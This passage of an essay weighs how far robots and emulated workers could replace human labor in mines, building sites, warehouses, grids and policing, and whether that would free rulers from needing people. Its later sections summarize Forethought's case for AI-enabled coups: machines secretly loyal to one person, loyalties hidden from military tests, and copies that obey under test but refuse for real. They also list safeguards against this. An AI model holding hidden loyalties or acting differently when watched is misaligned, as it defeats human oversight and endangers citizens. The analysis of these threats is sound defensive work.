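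Fast minds would be most useful for practice. A thousandfold speedup would fit a year of training into about nine hours if the body were also simulated. In the *TeleMoMa* tests, operators took about as long to cover a table or slide a chair in simulation as with the real robot, which is encouraging. But neither task depends much on fine touch. For a plumber to learn anything useful about a new robot hand, the simulation would have to reproduce friction and slipping accurately.

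The other way to match a fast mind to a body is to make the body smaller. A muscle or motor's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows with the square of its length, while the weight it has to move grows with the cube. A limb half as long can therefore accelerate twice as fast over half the distance, so it finishes each movement in half the time. In his 1994 essay, Hanson calculated that an upload running about 260 times faster than a human could have a human-shaped body about seven millimeters tall, with its brain inside. The body would use 16 watts and glow from the heat unless it stayed underwater.

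A crew of seven-millimeter workers might inspect the inside of a pump or assemble tiny parts very quickly. But each would have only about 1/68,000 of a person's strength. If a person can lift 20 kilograms, one of these workers could lift about a third of a gram. Changing a transformer would therefore still take a full-size machine moving at ordinary speed.

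## Robots in mining, construction, logistics and repair

Full-size machines already move rock, parcels and passengers with nobody on board. They run on ordinary software, so some of the physical work in the supply base can be done without human bodies even before any worker is emulated. But every one of these machines still has people working around it. How close each kind of work is to running without them depends on what the machines do, which tasks they leave to people, how many people those tasks need, and how often the machines fail.

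### Driverless mines

Haul trucks repeatedly carry rock from the shovel to the crusher or waste dump, on private roads where the mine controls all traffic. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling driverless haul trucks in 2008. According to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*, the company has now put 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks to work, and its customers have used the system to move more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material.

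GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including some that are only "autonomous-ready". The same count a year earlier was 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). Almost all of the growth was in China, where the number rose from 2,090 to 3,843, while in the rest of the world it rose from 1,742 to 1,841. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) found only 426 autonomous drills worldwide, and crews usually still load the holes with explosives.

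A conventional haul truck needs about 4.5 people because it needs a driver on every shift of the week. A driverless truck needs fewer than 0.8, according to *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed. If every truck in GlobalData's count ran without a driver, about 21,000 jobs would be eliminated worldwide.

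Driverless trucks need far fewer staff, but they reduce a mine's total workforce only slightly. Gudai-Darri, an iron ore mine that Rio Tinto opened in Western Australia in 2022, has driverless trucks, trains, drills and water trucks. Robots also work in its ore laboratory and carry parts around its workshop, according to Global Mining Review's *Rio Tinto opens Gudai-Darri*. Caterpillar's *Gudai-Darri mine* describes a planned fleet of 20 driverless trucks. Those trucks would have needed about 90 people with drivers and about 16 without, a difference of roughly 74 jobs. Rio Tinto's *First ore delivered at Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in the Pilbara* put the mine's permanent workforce at around 600 even with this automation.

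Some of the remaining workers are far from the machines they oversee. Rio Tinto runs its trucks, trains and drills from a center near Perth airport, more than 1,500 kilometers away, where former drivers watch the fleet from a console, according to the trade magazine Mine. National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* describes ore trains 2.4 kilometers long that run from 16 mines to two ports with nobody aboard, and says the company had to retrain its maintenance and operations staff for them. An emulation could take over the consoles at once because that work doesn't require a robot body. Chimbwanda and colleagues report a shortage of people who can do this work.

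The other workers are on the ground. Once a mine's trucks drive themselves, its output depends on its shovels, crushers, road upkeep, fueling and blasting, according to the mining journal Skillings. Krishnan reports that driverless trucks at Vale's Salobo copper mine in Brazil share the site with manually driven equipment, service trucks and light vehicles. A Michigan quarry that ordered driverless trucks in May 2026 also ordered separate aids for its loaders and "staff-supported equipment" (Caterpillar, 2026).

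Driverless mining trucks are reliable. Chimbwanda and colleagues cite figures for Rio Tinto's fleet in 2017, when each driverless truck worked 700 hours more than a crewed one and cost 15 percent less to operate. But driverless trucks need smoother and better-drained roads than human drivers do, and they rely on satellite positioning and a fast radio network, so a network fault can stop the whole fleet. The mine needs far fewer drivers but depends more on its network technicians and road crews.

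The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia took about five years to go from its first trials to a large fleet of driverless trucks. The trials began in April 2020 with converted diesel trucks, which reached 87 percent of human drivers' productivity in early tests and 120 percent by 2024, according to Huawei, which supplies the network and so has a commercial interest in the results. In May 2025 the mine put 100 electric trucks without cabs to work. The site used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers, according to Mining Technology's *Yimin coal mine*. Machines now swap the batteries in about five minutes, and more than 98 percent of swaps succeed. If each truck needed five swaps a day, a two percent failure rate would mean ten failed swaps a day across the 100 trucks, which people would presumably have to fix.

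Automation is also concentrated in a few very large mines. Of the almost 300 mines covered by Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, ten have 30 percent of the autonomous equipment, and a single Chinese coal mine has 420 driverless trucks. Large mines can spread the cost of a private network and control room over many trucks, which small mines can't do. The computers that run the emulations may depend on both large mines and small ones that supply obscure but essential minerals.

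### Building sites

The Gudai-Darri mine took 14 million hours of work to build. At full-time hours, that is about 7,000 years of work for one person, or nearly 12 years for the mine's whole permanent staff. For an owner who wants to expand, construction may well be a bigger problem than mining. It is also much less automated, because each site changes every day and the workers leave when it is finished.

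In construction, automation has gone furthest in earthmoving. Bulldozers that use satellite guidance to hold the blade at the right height are common, though a person still drives them. Built Robotics, an American company, sells equipment that lets an excavator dig a trench with nobody in the cab, and Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, is working on excavators that can dig and load by themselves. People set out the work area, bring fuel and deal with unexpected obstacles in the ground, such as a pipe that isn't on the plans.

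A bricklaying robot called SAM does the repetitive part of the job. It can lay about 3,000 bricks a day, while a mason lays perhaps 500. But it needs one worker to load bricks and mortar and another to clean up the joints, and masons still build the corners. Comparing the two figures therefore exaggerates the labor saved, since it takes a small team to lay the 3,000 bricks.

Solar farms suit robots better because installing panels means repeating the same few movements thousands of times on open ground. The power company AES claimed in 2024 that its robot, which lifts heavy panels into position, halved both the time and cost of installation. People still make the electrical connections.

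Wiring a building remains almost entirely manual. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that reads a digital plan and drills the holes in a ceiling, but a worker has to move it from place to place. Electricians then hang the brackets and pull the cable, working from ladders in half-finished rooms around other trades.

### Warehouses and roads

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but it still had more than 1.5 million employees. Most of the robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a person, who does the work that requires hands. Amazon says that Vulcan, its robot arm with a sense of touch, can handle about 75 percent of the items in its warehouses at roughly human speed and passes the rest to people. An emulated warehouse worker controlling the same arm might be able to handle some of the remaining items, but others will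 need a better gripper, no matter how capable the operator is.

Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads up to 700 cardboard boxes an hour from trailers, and the logistics company DHL agreed in 2025 to take 1,000 more of them. People still unload sacks, furniture and collapsed boxes.

Driverless trucks on public roads do best on long, predictable highways. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last-mile delivery* (2025) reports early commercial services in China, Europe, Japan, the Middle East and the United States, and names the interstate between Dallas and Houston as a typical route. Aurora began running trucks there in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request. At the depot, people inspect and fuel these trucks and connect the trailers, and human drivers often take the trailers the last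 few miles.

American rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road, which takes a person about a minute. A driverless truck can't do that, so Aurora spent more than two years seeking permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

Robotaxis need far fewer people per vehicle than driverless mining trucks. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 employees, so each car needed about a tenth of a person, compared with up to 0.8 for a mining truck. The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 per car per day.

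Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars rather than drive them. They answer queries that a car sends when its software is uncertain, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo told Congress that some American staff could move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour but had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and four other companies how often their assistants step in, which would be the best single measure of reliability.

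The tenth of a person also excludes the workers who clean the car, charge it, change its tires and collect it when it breaks down. In San Francisco, police or firefighters occasionally have to deal with a stuck car, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026). In Atlanta in early 2026, Waymo tried paying food-delivery couriers to close doors that passengers had left open, since the car can't leave until somebody shuts them. An emulated driver, however skilled, couldn't shut them either. Waymo's solution is a newer car with doors that close themselves.

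Once the driving worked, Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, the fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo reportedly plans to increase it fivefold in 14 months. California alone had 1.53 million driverless rides in September, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, but according to IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a car able to drive anywhere is "not currently in sight".

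### Chip factories and data centers

A modern chip factory already handles its wafers without people. Small vehicles on overhead tracks carry them in sealed pods from one machine to the next, and software routes each pod. TSMC still expects its first three factories in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people. Many of them maintain the machines, and toolmakers such as ASML post their own engineers at customers' factories to help.

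This fits Lee's guess that the routine work is already automated and that people are there to handle faults. A technician may have to open a vacuum chamber, replace a worn part without leaving any dust, and then restore the machine's exact earlier settings. Emulated engineers could do most of the diagnosis from the machine's readings, but someone would still have to replace the part by hand.

Data centers need fewer people than almost anything else in the supply base. Auditors for the Virginia legislature estimated in 2024 that a typical one employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once it is running, including guards as well as technicians. Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots that unplug, clean and reconnect optical cables, which is one of the most common small repairs. A server hall is flat, well lit and full of identical racks, so it is one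 of the easiest places for a robot to do repairs. Repairing the pumps and switchgear next door is harder for robots, and construction work is harder still.

### Power lines and storms

Drones and helicopters now do much of the power line inspection, but people do the repairs. Some American crews use a remote-controlled arm on a truck to hold live wires out of the way while they change an insulator. In 2024, the Japanese railway company JR West began using a large two-armed robot on a crane to work on overhead lines. The operator controls it from a cab below, wearing a headset, which avoids the risk of a fall but still takes a person's skill. An emulated lineworker could replace that operator straight away. However, trucks can't reach many of the poles in forests and back gardens.

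Storms determine how many repair workers a power grid needs. After Hurricane Milton hit Florida in October 2024, utilities assembled more than 50,000 workers from across the United States and Canada to restore power. Most had been doing ordinary jobs elsewhere the week before. An owner who relied on robots would need enough of them for the worst week in several years, or would have to accept a longer blackout.

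Slow robots make this worse. If crews working 16-hour days restored power to a region in five days, the same number of robots, working six times slower but around the clock, would take 20. A data center would run out of diesel long before then.

### Who repairs the robots

Lee's objection to humanoid robots is as much about repair as about hands. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He points out that a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut.

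The number of technicians that a fleet needs is easy to work out. Let T be the hours a robot works between failures, r the hours a technician spends on each repair and a the share of the week the robot works. One technician on a 40-hour week can look after

n = 40T / (168 × a × r)

robots. The table assumes that each repair takes four hours and that the robots work 80 percent of the time. Both figures are invented.

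| Working hours between failures | Robots per technician | Technicians per million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 134 (about one week) | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 13,400 |
| 5,000 | 372 | 2,700 |

A million robots that each broke down weekly would again require 100,000 skilled people to repair them, all of whom could stop the fleet. If the robots ran for 5,000 hours between failures, one company could employ all the technicians needed.

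Robots could also repair each other. If a robot took six times as long as a technician, each repair would use 24 hours of robot work. If each robot broke down weekly, repairs would take up 24 of every 134 working hours, or 18 percent of the fleet's time. That is a large loss but a sustainable one, so poor reliability alone doesn't keep an owner dependent on people. However, the fleet would need many replacement elbow motors, and robots with hands good enough to install them.

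An ordinary company has a stricter test, because the robot must pay for itself before it wears out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would do so in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop work. This assumes that the robot works as fast as the person. If it wore out after one week, it would have saved $5,040 in labor costs.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

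Makers are shipping many more humanoid robots than a year ago. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. It gives a projection of 60,000 for the year, which would require more than twice as many in the second half as in the first. For comparison, factories install around half a million conventional industrial robots a year.

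Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary, partly because the word "humanoid" covers different machines. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while IDC, another research firm, counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells half-sized as well as full-sized models, according to The Robot Report. Omdia credited Unitree, another Chinese company, with 4,200 robots, but a source close to Unitree told the South China Morning Post that it had shipped more than 5,500, all of them with two legs. Tesla, Figure and Agility shipped about 150 each, according to the newspaper's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026).

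Robots that have been shipped may not be doing productive work. IDC lists six main uses, and the first four are entertainment, research, data collection and guiding visitors. Data collection, in which people often steer the robots to make training recordings, takes more human labor than the tasks themselves. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses rose from about half of shipments to more than 70 percent in a year, though "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers.

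The published results from paid work are few and modest. Figure's robots spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they moved sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Someone on a 40-hour week would work those hours in about 31 weeks. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other component, and a robot without good hands would struggle to repair their small motors and wires.

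Agility's robot, Digit, has carried plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia since mid-2024. It passed 100,000 crates in November 2025, an average of fewer than 300 per working day. A person moving one crate every 15 seconds would match that daily average in a little over an hour. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, said in early 2026 that its factory humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at a few jobs such as stacking boxes. At that rate, Binder's six weeks would become 12 to 20, which would still be good value if the robot lasted.

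Robot makers rarely publish the average hours between failures, which would be better evidence of reliability than any video. Figure's 1,250 hours show that its robots could do a useful amount of work with engineers on call, but not how long one would run without them.

The software that controls such robots has improved, mainly on tasks that people have demonstrated to it. Binder notes that systems trained on recordings of human operators can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using simple grippers. In 2025, the startup Physical Intelligence tested a model in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It could put away dishes and make a bed, but with frequent mistakes. A later model made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household jobs, the winning entry scored 26 percent, even though entrants had thousands of demonstrations of the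 same jobs to learn from and received partial credit for unfinished work.

These models adapt to unfamiliar rooms more easily than to unfamiliar tasks. Repair consists largely of unfamiliar tasks, since a machine that always broke in the same way would have been redesigned. An emulated mechanic would have decades of practice with strange faults, so copied minds would handle such tasks much better than the control software of 2025.

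### Specialized machines or general-purpose robots

Lee expects the future to look like Gudai-Darri or an Amazon warehouse, where specialized machines do most of each job and people load, unload and repair them. His favorite example is Starship, which makes small delivery robots that travel on sidewalks at four miles an hour. He saw them working well at a university six years before his debate with Cotra and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. As far as he can tell, this is because the robots needed to be more reliable and easier to repair, people had to look after them, and delivering lunch wasn't very profitable, rather than because a breakthrough was missing.

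Lee draws a second lesson from Waymo. Ten years earlier, its software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent proved very hard. The last percent of an electrician's work might be just as slow to automate, and Lee thinks people will go on doing it in the meantime.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take the remaining jobs. She compares robotics to software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, using methods that were useless for anything else. Broad training later produced conversation, essays and computer code at around the same time. She places self-driving cars between these two stages because they handle a wide range of scenes but can only drive. She argues that machines able to do the mining, power-line work and maintenance, and to deal with surprises, will have to be general-purpose,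 and she thinks better control will make them so.

Waymo's recent growth supports her view more than Lee's account suggests. Growth was slow while the software was unreliable, and then rides increased tenfold in under two years. But Waymo puts its software into cars, which have more than a century of engineering behind them and repair shops in most towns. Humanoid robots have neither, so even with good control they might work but not become widely used, as happened with Starship's robots.

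Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids are being made, and she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine". He said that if their numbers took off, even if their hands were still poor, it would suggest he was wrong, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year before, which counts against his view on that test. His other measures are cost, capability and ease of repair, and the results from BMW and Georgia don't show that humanoids have met those standards.

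### What an emulated operator could take over

The quickest gains would come from machines that work well today and have a person at the controls. Mines already operate some drills and loaders remotely, and an emulated driver could use the same link. A bulldozer's hydraulics supply the force and its driver controls it with a few levers and pedals, so an emulated driver wouldn't need robotic hands. The same is true of graders, cranes, excavators and forklifts.

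Jobs that end in a hand would change much less.

| Work | What better control could take over | What still needs better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and dispatching driverless fleets | All of it | Nothing |
| Driving loaders, bulldozers, cranes and forklifts | Nearly all the driving | Remote-control kits for older machines |
| Picking, packing and unloading | Many of the items that now go to people | Grippers for soft, tangled or awkward things |
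| Planned work on overhead lines | Operating the arm | Bodies that can climb, or cross rough ground |
| Replacing parts in server halls | Most repairs at the rack | Hands for pumps and switchgear |
| Wiring, pipefitting and work in crawl spaces | Planning and checking | Small, strong bodies with touch |
| Mending chip tools and robots | Finding the fault | Precise hands, or parts made for robots to change |

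Redesigned equipment, like Waymo's new doors, could move some of the table's lower rows up. But at existing sites somebody has to fit the new parts, and robots are worst at that kind of work.

American mining gives a rough idea of how many driving jobs there are for each repair job. NIOSH, the federal agency for workplace safety research, cites a 2018 count of about 38,140 drivers of heavy and industrial trucks in mining and its support services, and 8,410 heavy-vehicle mechanics. Software or emulations that controlled the trucks well could in principle do the work of the drivers, who make up 82 percent of the two groups combined. The mechanics would have more work than before, because driverless trucks run for more hours and carry more equipment that can break.

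## Policing and armed force without human bodies

A mechanic who hates the government can still repair a haul truck well. A ruler needs more from soldiers and police, who have to carry out orders they may find repugnant, sometimes against people they know. A ruler also sends them when others refuse to work, as at Iraq's K3 pumping station, and usually has nobody else to send if the soldiers and police refuse too.

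Obedient machines could therefore give a ruler less reason to fear workers long before machines could run a mine or a power grid. Until then, the ruler would still need millions of workers.

### Armies that stood aside

The protests that brought down Bangladesh's government in 2024 began over a quota for government jobs. OHCHR's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), a United Nations fact-finding report, describes how the government responded with increasing violence. From July 19, police and paramilitary units fired live ammunition indiscriminately, and as many as 1,400 people may have died during the protests. The shooting didn't end the unrest, and on July 20 the government sent in the army.

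Some witnesses told the investigators that junior officers increasingly resisted orders to shoot civilians and told the army chief so at a large meeting on August 3. The following night he and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, according to *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). On August 5 protesters marched on the capital. Police shot and killed many of them, but the army and border guards mostly let the marchers pass. The army chief told the prime minister's office that he could not keep the crowd from her residence, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Sheikh Hasina left by helicopter at about 2 p.m.

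The police had obeyed to the end, and the surveillance had worked. Intelligence agencies used it to help with mass arrests, and the security forces detained more than 11,700 people. Hasina fell because the army stood aside, without having to join the other side.

In Madagascar, a single elite army unit seems to have been decisive. The unit, CAPSAT, joined youth-led protests in October 2025 and told other units to refuse to shoot, as DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reported. President Andry Rajoelina fled. On October 14, a colonel from CAPSAT announced that the military had taken power, according to Taha's *Madagascar protests* (2025). *Under pressure?* (2025), a study of protests between 1970 and 2022, finds that defections by military leaders more often lead to abrupt changes of regime, while defections by civilian leaders are more likely to push a ruler into democratic reforms.

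These cases fit a wider pattern. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer surveyed forty mass protests against dictators between 1946 and 2014 in *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018) and concluded that the military decides whether the regime survives. Erica Chenoweth, who reviewed more than 100 civil resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with Maria Stephan, writes in Dawson College's *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017) that defections by security forces "dramatically increase" a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Campaigns that are already winning may also cause some of these defections, since soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that looks beaten.

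Why security forces defect is less clear. Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, argue that peaceful campaigns win over more of the government's supporters than armed ones do. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence on this limited and mixed, partly because earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They find that peaceful campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common when the campaign is violent. Bangladesh's army mostly shirked, which was enough to bring down the government.

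Rulers already have ways to keep soldiers loyal. In *The "dictator's endgame"*, Croissant and colleagues compare Burma, Sudan and East Germany and find that generals defend a dictator when their own safety and income depend on his survival. Rulers can also divide their forces into specialized organizations. Peace Science Digest reports that in an average country facing an opposition campaign, increasing specialization from minimal to moderate cuts the likelihood of defection in a given year from 76 percent to 14 percent. The figures appear to come from Dworschak (2020). If they are roughly right, a ruler could greatly reduce the risk of refusal without robots. But 14 percent a year is still a serious risk, and generals whose loyalty depends on payment can demand more money.

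### Police work that needs a body

Police forces are small compared with the populations they control. The FBI counted 2.4 sworn officers per 1,000 inhabitants in the United States in 2019, and Eurostat's average for the European Union in 2020–22 was about 3.4. At three per 1,000, a country of 50 million people has 150,000 officers. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, so at most about 36,000 officers are on duty at any moment, or one for every 1,400 residents.

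Such low numbers are enough only because most people obey most laws without an officer nearby. An unpopular ruler would probably need more. The figures also leave out soldiers and prison staff. American prisons and jails employ roughly one correctional officer for every five prisoners, counting all shifts.

Emulated detectives could do much of this work without bodies.

| Work | What software can do | What needs a body |
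|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Watch cameras and decide where to send officers | Stepping between people |
| Investigation | Compare faces, license plates, calls and payments | Collecting physical evidence |
| Search | Read files and messages | Opening bags, cars and houses |
| Arrest | Find the person | Holding and moving someone who resists |
| Guarding a site | Notice an intruder | Keeping the intruder out |
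| Detention | Watch cells and control electric locks | Moving, treating and separating prisoners |

Arresting someone is probably harder for a robot than most repairs. A pump stays still while a robot fixes it, even if the robot takes six times as long as a person would. Someone resisting arrest will pull away or run, and the robot has to hold on without breaking the person's arm. An emulated officer would know how to do this, but she would need fast limbs and a good sense of touch, which today's robots lack.

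Killing requires much less dexterity than arresting, so a ruler might have machines that can kill long before having machines that can make arrests. Governing by killing alone would be clumsy, especially for a ruler who still needed people to work. It might also fail to stop protests, as the police killings in Bangladesh did.

### One watcher for every resident

Shulman thought that a government with one emulated observer for each of the other residents could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal democratic constitution, but could also create a permanent totalitarian state. Each new copy taking over a watch would know nothing about the person she was watching, so she would have to read a file first or start from a later saved state that included some knowledge of that person.

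Constant surveillance could achieve a lot by itself. The ruler could learn who was organizing a strike before it began. A government that controls the banks and phone networks can also punish people without touching them. When truck drivers blockaded central Ottawa in February 2022, Canadian banks used emergency powers to freeze more than 200 accounts. But the trucks stayed, and local towing firms had refused to move them. A large force of police from across Canada had to clear the streets, and they made nearly 200 arrests.

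East Germany came closer than any other state to Shulman's picture. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants, or roughly one watcher for every 60 residents. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew about the march in advance, but the security forces did not stop it. Croissant and colleagues note that the ruling party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, but soon fell anyway. The East German army stayed in its barracks, according to BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame*.

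Shulman's ratio is 60 times higher than the Stasi's, and his watchers would never get bored or lie in their reports, so they would be much better at catching people one at a time. If only a few residents disobey at once, officers can deal with each of them, and everyone else can see that disobedience is hopeless. But if one resident in 500 disobeyed on the same afternoon in the country of 50 million, the watchers could identify all 100,000 people but couldn't physically move them, and there would be nearly three times as many of them as officers on duty.

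### Soldiers that cannot refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person seize a state with no human supporters at all. Even dictators currently rely on soldiers, officials and workers, so power is spread across many people who might refuse. The military version of the argument has four premises:

1. Machines can fully replace human soldiers.
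2. The machines are loyal to one person or a small group.
3. The armed forces deploy enough of them, or the group builds its own.
4. The remaining forces do not intervene.

The argument is about AI systems, but emulated soldiers in machine bodies could fill the same role. Forethought assumes premise 1 because it considers AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to control robots that replace both soldiers and manual laborers. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment.

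Military machines could be made loyal openly or in secret. A head of state could insist that they obey the commander in chief, as drones already follow orders without checking whether the orders are legal. Davidson thinks this would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. The head of an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty that the military's tests don't detect. Forethought also considers hackers who take over machines that were loyal to someone else.

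A ruler with an army of emulations would rely on Shulman's loyalty tests. In a human army, some units may refuse an order while others obey, but copies of one person started from the same saved state would probably all refuse or all obey. The tests might not reveal which, because a copy who suspects a test might obey, then refuse when the crowd is real.

Premise 4 is the reason a coup might need only a small force. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Davidson thinks this is because soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side the others expect to win. A minority can succeed if the majority never learns that it is the majority. In mature democracies this works against coups, because soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10 percent of military machines to be secretly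 loyal to one person if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Caution, rivals and maintenance crews

Armed forces might decline to buy machines that could overthrow the government. Forethought accepts that they will be cautious, but expects competition with other countries to override this, particularly in a war or a crisis. That worry is reasonable, but militaries could adopt such machines quickly without skipping every check. Davidson himself told AXRP that militaries take security seriously, already watch for foreign spies and may have people or other AI systems review the designs. He thinks it might be very hard for an AI company to keep hidden control over so many different systems, though a head of state who demands loyalty openly would not need to hide it.

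Rival forces are a bigger difficulty, since premise 4 assumes that they do nothing. Davidson concedes that a third of an army cannot stage a coup against the other two-thirds if the majority know that they all oppose it. Machines clearly instructed to resist illegal orders would not hesitate as human soldiers do, so their default behavior when orders conflict could decide the outcome. Foreign armies could also intervene, though Forethought fears that one country might get too far ahead for others to stop it.

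Forethought does not discuss who would maintain the machines. It would presumably answer that robots able to replace manual laborers could also maintain other robots. This relies on premise 4 of the argument about emulations, that machines can do the physical work. If that premise is false, mechanics have some of the power that soldiers have now.

How much power maintenance crews have depends on how long the machines can run without service. Crews who have to service the machines before every use could refuse on the first day of a coup. If the machines can run for weeks, a three-day coup may be over before a mechanic's refusal matters. Holding the country afterward takes years, so the new ruler would eventually need either willing crews or robots that can replace them.

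### Keeping control divided

Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. One option is for large groups of machines to take orders only through human officers who each command a few of them. Another is to require several people to approve each order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Governments would buy from more than one supplier, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. The machines would have a remote off-switch that works even if their AI doesn't cooperate. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an uprising.

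Several of these measures deliberately keep rulers dependent on people. They would also rule out the ideologically uniform police force that Shulman describes. A government could buy robot bodies from five companies and still run copies of the same mind in all of them, so the equivalent safeguard for emulations would be to copy many different people, chosen and tested by different institutions.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove some of these protections, but it argues that other officials would resist losing their share of control, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. It also wants oversight of any automated factory that could quickly switch from making general-purpose robots to making military ones, whatever its stated purpose.

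### Police robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

The police robots now in use mostly carry cameras. New York's police tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it. In Shenzhen in early 2025, a humanoid robot walked beside officers on patrol and waved at passers-by. Hangzhou put a robot at a busy road junction that December to direct traffic and warn riders who weren't wearing helmets.

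Robots are more useful where an officer might get hurt. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical units in the United States and Canada were using Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that an officer operates from a safe distance. Many American police departments also send drones to emergency calls. In Chula Vista, California, which started doing so in 2018, a pilot at police headquarters can often see the scene before a patrol car gets there. The video sometimes shows that no one needs to go, but officers still make any arrests.

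Military machines do far more. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. That July, a Ukrainian brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that unmanned machines had captured a position by themselves, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. Outsiders can't easily check such claims from a country at war. On many of the missions, the robots carried supplies or evacuated the wounded.

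Unmanned vehicles still need people to run them. In Ukraine, people steer most of these machines, and others charge them, load them and fix their radios. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Reaper, a larger drone, in the air for 24 hours took about 180 people, though the number may have changed since. Many of the 180 analyzed video or controlled the aircraft, which emulations could do from a data center. The mechanics and the crews who prepared the aircraft for takeoff had to be on site.

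### How many machines a ruler would need

A police force needs far fewer bodies than an economy. Suppose that software did half the work of the 150,000 officers in the country of 50 million, leaving enough for 75,000 people. If robots worked as fast as officers and were available for 80 percent of the week, each would replace 3.36 officers, so

75,000 / 3.36 ≈ 22,000 robots

The same calculation gives about 3.6 million robots for a world population of eight billion. The assumption that software could do half the work is invented, and no robot today could do the other half. The estimate also covers only ordinary days, so the 22,000 robots would have as much trouble with 100,000 protesters as the officers they replaced.

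Such a force would need few people to repair it. At four hours of work per repair, 22,000 robots need about 2,200 technicians if they break down weekly. If they run for 5,000 hours between failures, they need only about 60, few enough for a ruler to know by name. The ruler could also store 11,000 spare robots, which would last five years if a tenth of the force wore out each year, whereas nobody could store five years' worth of everything an economy uses.

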